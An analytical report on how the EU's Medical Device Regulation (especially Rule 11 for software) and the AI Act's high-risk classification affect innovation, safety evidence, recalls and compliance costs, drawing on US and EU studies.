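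After devices moved from Class III to II, hospitalisations rose by an estimated three or so a year relative to each of the three comparison groups, but chance is an unlikely explanation only in the matched comparison. More patients probably used these devices after the change, which would raise the count even if each device were just as safe. Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 device types to procedures, too few to adjust for use. The results are therefore better summarised as no clear evidence of harm than as no increase.

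### When more testing is worth the wait

Rogers counts products and patents, but having more products doesn't necessarily leave patients better off. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to measure the benefit itself for coronary stents, the tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. They used monthly prices and sales at many American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013, when the US required much larger trials than the EU.

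On average, European doctors had 39 stents to choose from and American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived about ten months earlier in Europe. But 20% of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved, and the European trials were much smaller.

Grennan and Town then looked at how European doctors used stents that were still in American trials. Use became steadier and increased over time. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern, so doctors seem to have learned from trials and hardly at all from ordinary use. The comparison is clever because both groups were on sale in the same hospitals under the same European rules. It assumes that doctors would have learned as much about the untested stents if their makers had run trials.

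The two economists used these patterns to build a model of the whole market. In the model, extra testing reduces uncertainty but delays each stent and costs its maker $1.6 million a month. They estimated the length of extra trials that would maximise total surplus, which is the benefit to patients plus the makers' profits. In each range below, the lower figure applies if makers drop stents that can't earn back the cost of a trial, and the higher figure applies if they launch every stent.

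| Assumption | Best extra testing beyond EU rules | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| Europe also learns from US trials | 6–13 months | 1.0–2.7% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 0–17 months | 0–6.3% |
| Doctors are half as uncertain about quality | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Doctors are twice as uncertain about quality | 18–19 months | 10.2–13.1% |

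American rules were close to the best policy for stents. European rules were too lax, though less so after accounting for Europe's free use of American evidence. How strict the rules should be depends heavily on how uncertain doctors are about a new product. Testing is hardly worthwhile for a device whose quality doctors can already predict.

The model also assumes that trial length doesn't affect the supply of inventions. If longer trials discourage companies from developing stents, as Rogers's results suggest they might, the best length is shorter than 16 months. Rogers examines the supply of new products but doesn't fully measure what each one is worth to patients. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, and Fiedler considers Rogers's results broadly consistent with the stent comparison.

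The studies also bear on different parts of the MDR. The work on stents is about how much clinical evidence a high-risk device should need, so it offers some support for the MDR's stricter evidence rules for implants but is of very little help in judging Rule 11. The EU and the US already checked the safety of every stent before sale, and Grennan and Town warn that their results apply least to cases where the question is whether to regulate at all.

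### Why the first product waits longest

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared devices approved by the FDA from 1977 to 2007. The first product of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than the second, which implies approval times of roughly 28 and 21 months. Stern estimates that a delay of that length adds up to at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The devices included stents, mitral valve repair devices and silicone breast implants, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

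Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the delay probably came more from the lack of an established procedure than from difficult science. Svempe, who applies the result to medical software, points out that later makers benefit from guidance that regulators publish after the first case. Later makers might gain less in the EU because it has 51 notified bodies, so their files may go to assessors who never saw the first maker's.

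Stern's comparison can't show how many pioneers a rule deters, because every product in it went through the same approval system and companies that never applied aren't in the data. It does suggest that clear guidance for a new kind of software could shorten the wait that comes with a higher class, without moving the product to a lower one.

### Reading the American results backwards

Rule 11 mostly required a check before sale for software that had not needed one. The closest American equivalent is the reverse of the move from Class II to Class I. The increases of 140% or more come from devices moved out of Class III, so they don't apply to an app that predicts migraines.

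The number of new firms patenting rose 72%, from about 7.5 a year to 12.8, after moves to Class I. The same change in reverse would be a fall of 42%, because it starts from the higher number. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the fall would be roughly 17% to 55%.

Even that range may not apply to the EU. Raising a class doesn't erase what companies already know, and the transition rules let many older apps stay on sale until 2028, so the reverse effect could be smaller or slower. The median quality-system certificate, at €50,000, also costs far less than the $24 million in the American survey, although the American figure covers much more than the review. But the typical European wait of 13 to 18 months is longer than the ten-month average delay in US Class II, and delay does the most harm to firms without other income.

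The FDA also chose its devices carefully, requiring in 1998, among other things, that they have no reported deaths in earlier years and well-understood characteristics. Fiedler doubts that the results for Class III generalise, because the devices that moved differed greatly from those that stayed. Rule 11 moved software without such selection, from software for minor complaints to software that could miss a cancer. It makes more sense to borrow the American estimate for low-risk apps than for dangerous ones, where a fall in the number of new makers may be partly what the law was meant to achieve.

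Rule 11 probably reduced the number of new makers of low-risk medical software, perhaps by tens of per cent, and small, inexperienced firms probably account for most of the loss. This is an informed guess based on evidence about American hardware, and the effect could easily be much smaller.

### From hospital beds to apps

None of the 12 device types that Rogers follows out of Class III is stand-alone software. The closest is digital mammography, which uses an X-ray machine. A higher class could affect software more than these devices, because an app can cost little to build, so a fixed certification cost takes up a bigger share of its budget than it would for a spinal implant.

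A count of certified apps could also overstate the effect of reclassification, because it leaves out a migraine app that its maker relabels as a wellness product, even if people keep using it. Patents are a poor measure too, because the European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such" and many apps have no patent.

Rogers also found that safety after a move to a lower class tended to be better for older types of device. On average, the estimated effect turned from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to II and 63 years for moves from Class II to I. The 63-year figure is shaky because the pattern behind it could be chance under another of Rogers's measures of injuries. Still, smartphone apps are less than 20 years old, and new kinds of software may have undiscovered faults. This is an argument for starting some software in a higher class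 and lowering it as experience builds up, which Rule 11 does not provide for.

Grennan and Town's model is a rough guide to testing software. For a migraine app, where a bad forecast is a minor problem, long trials are unlikely to be worthwhile. A mole-checking app involves more uncertainty and higher stakes, but its maker may be able to test it cheaply and quickly on existing images. In the model, faster learning makes testing more valuable and, beyond a certain point, shortens the best trial length.

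Learning after launch matters even more. In the model, if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, extra trials before sale would be unnecessary and total surplus would be up to 18% higher. Software can record every result it gives, which ought to help, but a mole-checking app's records don't show whether the mole turned out to be cancer unless someone links them to the hospital's. Consumers are also less expert than heart specialists, who follow new stents closely, so they may learn less from published evidence and rely more on someone having checked it.

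### What Europe has instead

Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, reviewed English-language work on the EU's device rules from 2017 to mid-2026. They found that the European evidence linking regulation to innovation comes from one economic model and one voluntary survey of manufacturers. Nobody had observed how many devices would have existed without the rules. The review could have missed studies in other languages, but the gap in the evidence is clear.

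The model estimates that three extra years of patent protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%, or total effort by 5.6% when the model includes the US market. The extra years would offset time lost to long assessments, because patents run from the date of filing. The 13% estimate is for a hypothetical remedy and does not measure the MDR's effect on development. No one has tested it against actual research spending. It is even less informative about apps, few of which depend on patents or fall into Class III.

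Stricter rules can also encourage innovation. Maresova (2022), in *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry*, argues that companies forced to raise prices may improve their products to justify the increase, and that safer devices could win customers from cheaper rivals. In Grennan and Town's model, only about half as many patients choose a stent if there is no testing at all, which supports part of this argument. Buyers of medical software could react the same way, and makers who sell to hospitals say a certificate is worth having. Maresova expected it would be several more years before anyone could judge the MDR by patents, the number of companies and financial results.

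A European version of Rogers's study could compare software that Rule 11 moved out of Class I with software that already needed a notified body. It could also use US data on the same products to separate the effect of European rules from worldwide changes in funding. But the European rules may also affect US launches. If ten companies launch in the US instead of the EU, the European count falls by ten and the American count rises by ten, so the comparison shows a loss of 20, twice the true European loss. Researchers would also have to start well before 2021 to account for products that makers rushed out under the old rules.

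Better data will be available from 2028, when an EU regulation from May 2026 will require notified bodies to publish how long their assessments take. The regulation also sets maximum times for each stage of certification from February 2027. Azamatov and colleagues suggest using the reforms of 2026 to 2028 as a natural experiment. For Rule 11, this would work best if the final text moves some software back to Class I and leaves similar software in IIa. Whether it does depends on how Parliament and the member states settle the wording on non-serious situations.

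## Whether stricter classification made software safer

Rule 11 probably kept some small makers of medical software off the EU market. Patients could still have been better off overall if the software that did reach them was safer than it would have been in Class I.

The argument for a higher class is that an independent reviewer reads the maker's file before patients use the product and may spot a fault the maker missed. A maker who expects questions may also test more thoroughly, and one with little evidence may not apply at all.

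In a survey for the European Commission's 2025 evaluation, 71% of notified bodies said more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate. Makers wrote those reports knowing an assessor would read them, so the reports that Class I makers keep on file are unlikely to be better. But a sound product can have a poor report, and there seems to be no public count of how often a notified body stops a fault that would have hurt someone.

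Deterrence is the weakest part of the argument. The withdrawals suggest that fees mostly drive out products with few buyers, whether or not the products work. Certification deters weak products only when their weakness makes it more expensive, for instance because the notified body insists on a new study.

### Devices that reached Europe first

The best-known evidence for tightening the old rules compares devices by where they first went on sale. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, safety alerts or recalls had been issued for 62 of the 232 devices that reached the EU first (27%) and 11 of the 77 that reached the US first (14%). After adjustment for device type, approval route, company size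 and other factors, the risk of an alert or recall at any given time was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Companies' choices are a more plausible explanation, since a company with thin evidence had good reason to start in Europe, and its product might have run into trouble wherever it launched. The 232 also include 103 devices that had no US approval by the end of the study, some of them perhaps because they had already disappointed in Europe. But if lax rules attract weak products, that is itself an argument against lax rules.

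Doctors had little published evidence to help them choose among these devices. Hwang and colleagues rated 75 of them as major innovations and found published results of the main trial for only 37. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 newly CE-marked heart devices, of which only seven also had US approval. The European approvals came three to seven years before the American ones. The researchers had to use Austrian reviews written for hospital payment decisions to assess the evidence behind the CE marks, because the notified bodies' files were secret.

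All this supports the MDR's stricter demands for evidence on high-risk hardware. Like the work on stents, it is much less relevant to Rule 11, because most devices of this kind already needed a notified body under the old directives.

### What the Commission's safety finding rests on

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) credits the MDR and its sister law on laboratory tests with benefits for patients "through stronger safety requirements and oversight mechanisms". These are obligations on companies and authorities, and they may or may not have led to fewer injuries. The Commission scored the laws' effectiveness in five areas, and only surveillance after sale got a positive score. The figures behind that score are mostly counts of activity.

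| What the Commission counted | Change |
|---|---|
| Serious incident reports on medical devices, 2022 to 2024 | Up more than 20% |
| Periodic safety reports, 2022 to 2024 | Up more than 30% |
| Corrective actions on products already sold, 2022 to 2024 | Up about 1% |
| Product samples that authorities checked, since the new rules applied | More than eight times as many |
| Exchanges between authorities about non-compliant devices, since the new rules applied | Up more than 25% |
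| On-site inspections, since the new rules applied | No change |

The Commission concedes that it can't tell whether the extra incident reports reflect a change in safety or only in reporting, partly because most devices on the market still date from the old rules. There are also no consolidated EU figures from before the MDR to compare with. Most incidents under the old rules led to no official measure, often because authorities lacked the capacity to investigate.

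Authorities recorded a rise of more than a fifth in incident reports, but only 26 of the 170 makers who answered the public consultation said they were now submitting more. A few companies may account for most of the increase, or authorities and makers may count reports differently. A quarter of respondents, mainly makers, said some of the serious incidents they had reported turned out not to meet the legal definition. That might explain why the number of corrective actions hardly changed.

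The Commission also points out that no major safety crisis has occurred under the new rules, but this is weak evidence that they improved safety. Three big scandals, over breast implants, metal hips and surgical mesh, occurred under the old directives in roughly twenty years. At that rate, the chance of having none in four and a half years is about one in two. Such scandals also take years to surface. The Commission has no estimate of how many incidents the stricter rules prevented.

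The remaining evidence is opinion, which is divided. In the public consultation, 46% of respondents agreed the MDR had helped protect patients' health. In a separate call for evidence, 89 of 253 contributors said the new laws had not yet made patients safer. The Commission interprets this as impatience with slow implementation, which is plausible for some of those contributors.

### Recalls of AI devices in the United States

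The US has better evidence on software because the FDA publishes lists of the AI devices it has authorised and of recalls. Two teams have linked these lists to study whether makers recall poorly tested AI devices more often.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 devices, of which 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 43% of them within a year of clearance. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

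*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly earlier version of the same FDA list and found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of this gap disappeared once the model adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the gap between them.

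Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information about clinical studies is associated with a higher risk of recall. Their standard was loose, since they counted a factor as harmful if their model gave it at least an 80% chance of raising the risk. They estimated that the risk was 39% higher when the information was missing, with a range from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. Clinical testing is therefore probably associated with fewer recalls, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

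The kind of testing may matter less than whether a device was tested at all. Among the recalled devices in Lee and colleagues' data, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a forward-looking trial. The groups are small, but the pattern favours COCIR's view that a study of existing images can be enough for diagnostic software.

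Recalls are also an awkward measure of quality. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too soon. But big companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to run a recall, in which case some of the difference comes from closer attention to faults rather than worse devices.

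The second pattern is that stand-alone software, which Rule 11 mainly affects, was recalled less often. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 14 of 664 stand-alone programs (2.1%), compared with 29 of 239 products that combine software with hardware (12.1%). Stand-alone software may be safer, but its makers can also often fix a fault with an update and never call it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count such updates.

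The FDA had authorised every device in these studies, so all of them had passed an outside review. The studies compare well-tested devices with poorly tested ones, and can't show what happens without outside review. They do show that outside review doesn't guarantee testing, since the FDA authorised 218 of the 903 devices, nearly a quarter, without a clinical performance study. Where there was a study, the public record often gave few details. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), whose recall data Ren and colleagues used, reports that the study design was published for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study.

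### Published evidence for European software

If the MDR forces makers to gather evidence, some of it should appear in journals. Antonissen and colleagues found peer-reviewed papers for 66% of CE-marked radiology AI products in 2023, up from 36% in 2020. Part of the rise comes from products getting older. Among the 85 products on both lists, the share rose from 39% to 81%, which implies that only about half of the newer products had a paper. That is still more than the share for the whole market in 2020, but research on medical AI was growing fast everywhere, so the MDR may not explain the difference.

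The content of the papers changed less. About a quarter went beyond accuracy to study how the software affected doctors' decisions, patients or costs, the same share as in 2020. The share of papers independent of the software's maker fell from 49% to 45%, which could be chance. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 6 of 16 CE-marked products that analyse lung nodules, and none of the 60 papers on the other products measured patient outcomes.

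Makers may have given their notified bodies much better evidence than this, but outsiders can't check. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) reproduces an email in which a private notified body said it worked on the maker's behalf and considered the clinical data commercially sensitive.

A more direct test of what a notified body adds for software would compare similar radiology programs that were classified differently under the MDD. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* counted 58 products that makers had self-certified in Class I and 66 in Class IIa, which a notified body had assessed. If the self-certified products had clearly more serious incidents per scan analysed, that would be the best evidence yet in favour of Rule 11. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and Europe's incident data would make it difficult.

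### Why incident counts mislead

Incident counts can rise because products get worse or because people get better at reporting problems. Between 2006 and 2010, the number of safety notices that makers sent to the UK regulator grew twelvefold, from 62 to 757 a year. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, compares these notices with the alerts that the regulator itself issued, which stayed between 73 and 100 a year. British devices can't have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so much of the increase must have come from better reporting. The dispute over American injury reports after the FDA lowered some device classes was also about a change in reporting.

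Comparing classes has a different problem, because regulators put the riskiest products under the strictest review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 American devices. Devices that went through full approval with clinical trials had 2.7 times the recall risk of those that took the easier route of showing equivalence to an existing product. For the most serious recalls, the risk was 7.3 times as high. This is weak evidence that clinical trials make devices dangerous, since a pacemaker has more ways to hurt someone than a thermometer. Likewise, if Class IIa software had more incidents than Class I software, it would not mean that notified bodies do harm.

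Many problems also never reach a database. In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither the FDA's database of incident reports nor the European safety notices, although some may have been listed under another name.

For Europe, Ren and colleagues had to collect safety notices from the websites of 18 national regulators. They found 909 matches, which fell to 179 separate notices after they removed duplicates and notices that concerned only accessories. Adding up the national figures would have counted each relevant notice almost four times on average. The notices also cover only cases in which the maker took corrective action, so they leave out incidents that the maker investigated and dismissed.

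The vigilance module of Eudamed, the EU's device database, is still missing. Makers will have to use it to file incident reports and corrective actions for the whole EU. *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), from Austria's device regulator BASG, does not list it among the four modules that became compulsory in May 2026. BSI, a notified body, wrote in December 2025 that the module should be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Makers then get six months before they must use it, so it would become compulsory in early 2027 at the earliest.

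Until then, researchers can't easily link an incident to a product's risk class or certificate across the EU. Nor can they see whether software that moved from Class I to IIa caused fewer problems afterwards. Even with the module, they will need to know how often people use each product to calculate an incident rate. BioMed Alliance, an umbrella group of European medical societies, also complains that doctors have no access to incident reports like those the FDA publishes.

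### The full safety sum

Even perfect incident data would cover only products that are on sale. The effect of a stricter class on patients' health is

*harm prevented among assessed products − health benefit lost from delayed or absent products − harm from uncertified substitutes*

| Part of the sum | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Alerts and recalls, mostly for hardware or in the US | Injuries avoided by assessing software in the EU |
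| Benefit lost | Length of the wait, and how many makers cancelled or withdrew products | How much the missing products would have helped |
| Harm from substitutes | Growing use of chatbots for health questions | How many people use one because of the rule, and how they fare |

None of the three has a figure in terms of health, so nobody can work out the sum. A rough calculation can still show what it depends on. Suppose an app would sell for 60 months without outside review, and that review delays it by 15. A share *p* of apps are faulty. Each month, a sound app does its users an amount of good *b*, and a faulty one does an amount of harm *h*. Assessors stop half of the faulty apps. Review then spares users all the harm that faulty apps would have done during the 15-month wait, and half of the harm in the remaining 45 months, which makes 37.5 months' worth. In exchange, users of sound apps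 lose 15 months of benefit. Leaving substitutes aside, review is worthwhile if

*p × h × 37.5 > (1 − p) × b × 15*

If 5% of apps are faulty, which is close to the share of AI devices with recalls in the US, a faulty app has to do about eight times as much harm in a month as a sound app does good. The table gives this ratio under other assumptions.

| Share of faulty apps | Review only delays apps | Review also drives away a quarter of apps | Review only delays apps, but users would notice faults after 15 months anyway |
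|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 30 | 98 |
| 5% | 8 | 12 | 38 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 8 |

The insulin calculator probably meets the eightfold threshold, because a sound one mostly saves users some arithmetic while a faulty one can put them in a coma. The migraine app probably doesn't, since it's hard to see how a wrong forecast could do eight times as much harm as a right one does good. The mole-checking app is a closer call than it looks, because a false all-clear can be fatal but delaying a sound app can also lead to deaths.

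The last column has the largest effect. Review is worth much less when faults come to light quickly, and among the AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study that were recalled, the median time from authorisation to recall was about 15 months. A migraine forecast proves right or wrong within days, whereas a missed melanoma can stay hidden for years. It would therefore be sensible to base classification partly on how quickly faults appear, but Rule 11 does not.

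Substitutes could raise or lower these ratios. Someone who can't get a certified app and turns to a chatbot or a wellness app may get bad advice, which adds to the harm from the rule. But if the substitute is decent, that person has lost less than the calculation assumes.

### Missing devices and weak evidence

Critics of the MDR focus on the lost benefit. In a 2024 review, Svempe points out that slower innovation could make patients less safe by delaying better products. She also found no data showing that devices had become safer or that the EU had fewer recalls. The critics' point is easy to accept for some implants. The Commission heard that shortages fall hardest on children, people with rare diseases and those who need implants in unusual sizes. In a 2024 industry survey it cites, only 52% of makers of orphan devices, which treat very small groups of patients, intended to move them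 to the new rules. National authorities have granted about 750 exemptions that let devices onto the market without the usual assessment because patients needed them. Some exemptions cover the same device in several countries, but the number suggests that the need is real and that the law can meet some of it.

Nobody has estimated how many people have died because of the missing devices. The evidence for software is even weaker, and there seems to be no documented case of a patient harmed because Rule 11 delayed an app. Companies that pay for certification have an obvious interest in arguing that the rules harm patients, but so do patients with no alternative treatment.

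Clinical groups put more weight on the harm that better evidence could prevent. BioMed Alliance's *Towards an MDR and IVDR that provide high-quality care for patients* (2025) supports simpler procedures but insists on keeping robust standards. It cites reviews that covered 641 studies of high-risk devices and more than 1.9 million patients but found limited published evidence. It also reports cases in which an expert panel judged the clinical data insufficient and the device apparently got its CE mark anyway. If that is right, the new system has not fully fixed the old one's main fault. Consumer organisations told the Commission that they valued the higher standards, and patient organisations called robust rules essential but wanted less disruption to care.

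The two camps disagree less than they appear to. BioMed Alliance, like many critics, wants special routes for orphan and children's devices. It also wants regulators to identify lower-risk devices that need no clinical study before sale, and to rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would help the maker of a migraine app whose notified body might otherwise demand a €500,000 study. The app would still be in Class IIa, because the class determines who reviews the evidence, while the alliance's proposal concerns how much evidence is required.

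## How AI laws decide that a system is high-risk

Placing medical software that uses AI in Class IIa generally makes it a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, which adds a second set of duties. The Act also classifies AI for hiring, lending and teaching as high-risk, but it uses a different test and usually requires no outside check.

Article 6 of the Act contains both tests. Article 6(1), the product route, covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Article 6(2), the list route, covers AI whose purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Under either route, the software must be AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An app that learned to forecast migraines from patients' records meets this definition, but one that adds up questionnaire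 scores by a fixed formula probably doesn't.

### Medical AI takes its status from Rule 11

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI Act builds on the risk classes in each sector's law for this route, without changing them or adding its own.

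Under guidance from MDCG (2025), devices are high-risk from Class IIa up, so ordinary Class I devices are not. Software that a hospital writes for itself under the MDR's exemption is not high-risk either, because no notified body reviews it.

| The migraine app | Notified body | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, as under the MDD | No | No |
| Class IIa, under Rule 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Class I again, if the MDR reform allows it | No | No |
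| Sold as a wellness product, if the label holds up | No | No |

The code and the harm from a wrong forecast are the same in every row. The maker can't get an exemption by arguing that this harm is small, because the Act's exemptions for low-risk systems apply only to the list route.

The old MDD classes would have kept many products out of the high-risk category, including the 58 radiology AI products that makers had self-certified. Osborne Clarke notes that the set of high-risk devices may change if the EU revises its classification rules for software.

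Makers of AI components have more room to avoid high-risk status. In 2026 EU lawmakers added a clause to Article 6 under which AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the European Commission's draft guidelines, for example, AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that only schedules the heating does not. This test tracks real danger more closely than anything in Rule 11, but it does little for a stand-alone medical app, which is itself the regulated product and not a component of one.

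### The Annex III list and its exemptions

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services, including credit, public benefits and some insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

Only certain uses within each area count. A system that scores people's creditworthiness is on the list, for example, but one that detects financial fraud is not.

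This is a broad trigger, since it depends on purpose, but the Act lets some systems out. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which the law takes to be the case when it does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
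- It detects departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the human judgement.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their work performance, finances, health or behaviour. A tool that reformats CVs can therefore be exempt, but one that scores applicants for reliability is always high-risk, even if the employer gives the score little weight or a recruiter makes the final decision. COCIR wants medical software to be placed in a lower class when a doctor oversees it, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

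The provider, the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name, decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration, but lawmakers only shortened the form. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Authorities can request the provider's assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems.

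Registration should make avoidance easier to study than it is under the MDR. Eudamed has no record of makers that sell their apps as wellness products, but the AI Act's database will include providers that claim an exemption from Annex III. It will still miss providers that think Annex III doesn't cover their product at all.

### When a general-purpose chatbot counts

The AI Act defines intended purpose much as the MDR does, by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about disclaimers than the court rulings on devices. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

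Under that reading, a chatbot sold to businesses "for any task" could be high-risk because customers can use it to rank job applicants. Providers will presumably respond by excluding hiring, credit and the other listed uses in all their materials. A customer that then turns the chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must give that customer documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing the chatbot into a high-risk system.

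General medical questions aren't on the Annex III list, so a chatbot that discusses chest pain is high-risk only if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. The AI Act leaves whether it is such a device to medical device law, under which the effect of a disclaimer is uncertain.

In a few cases, though, Annex III covers software that falls outside the MDR. It lists AI that recognises emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice, so a mood tracker of this kind sold as a wellness product may avoid device law and still be a high-risk AI system. Annex III also lists systems for sorting emergency patients, many of which are medical devices too. Under the 2026 amendments, the provider of a product covered by both routes follows the procedure in device law.

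The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law. It can also remove a use, but only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and its removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The draft guidelines also mention a yearly review of the list.

### What the provider must do, and who checks

Many of the duties for high-risk systems match those in the MDR, including risk management, technical documentation and incident reports after sale. Others are more specific to AI. Training data must be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must check it for biases. The system must log events automatically, and a person must be able to oversee and stop it. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

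Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Public bodies and some private ones, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

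| System | Who checks it before sale | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI in ordinary Class I | The maker alone | None apply |
| Medical AI in Class IIa or above | A notified body, as part of the MDR assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex III, biometrics | A notified body, or the provider alone if it follows official standards in full | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, all other uses | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
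| Annex III use with an exemption | The provider alone | None apply |

So "high-risk" means something quite different for a hiring tool than for a migraine app. The hiring tool's provider is in much the same position as a Class I device maker but has more duties. Most Annex III providers will pay nothing comparable to a notified body's fees and won't wait for a certificate, but nobody outside the company will look for mistakes before the system affects people.

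Makers of medical AI already have an assessor, the notified body under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The AI Act avoids a second assessment by having that body check the AI requirements as well. To keep doing so, notified bodies must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, half a year before the duties for devices begin. A notified body that doesn't apply will probably be unable to certify AI devices when makers need it.

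### How many systems the category covers

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. That estimate applied to a bill that lawmakers later changed, and the Commission had no register of AI systems to base it on.

The German organisation appliedAI published a more concrete estimate in 2023. Its reviewers used the draft Act to try to classify 106 AI systems that companies use in areas such as marketing, production and human resources. They judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in their sample was therefore between 18% and 58%, and even the lower figure is above the Commission's range.

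The review has weaknesses as a forecast. Its 106 systems were not a random sample of European AI, and the reviewers worked before lawmakers had settled the exemptions, which should lower the share of high-risk systems. But the unclear cases may matter more than that share, because a firm unsure whether its system is high-risk may take on duties the law doesn't require, or skip them and hope the authorities agree.

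The Commission's classification guidelines should have reduced that uncertainty by now. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and took comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter on the Act, expected the final version by the end of the year. No newer count seems to have replaced the two forecasts, and a good one would be hard to produce while the guidelines are still a draft.

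The share of AI systems that are high-risk also varies widely by use, which an average over all AI doesn't show. Because Rule 11 leaves so little software in Class I, nearly all AI that counts as a medical device will be high-risk, whereas AI for managing warehouse stock or writing advertising copy almost never will be.

### What the duties would cost

The cost estimates originally come from a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, led for the Commission. The study estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €29,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it.

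The Commission used lower figures when it proposed the Act. For the same €170,000 system, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The difference probably comes mostly from different assumptions about how much of the work providers would do without a law, since a careful developer already tests its system and documents the results.

The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank, used the study's figures to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. It also warned that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, roughly the study's highest price for a new quality management system plus a year's upkeep. Researchers at CEPS replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and that only companies not already doing any of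 the required work would pay the full amount.

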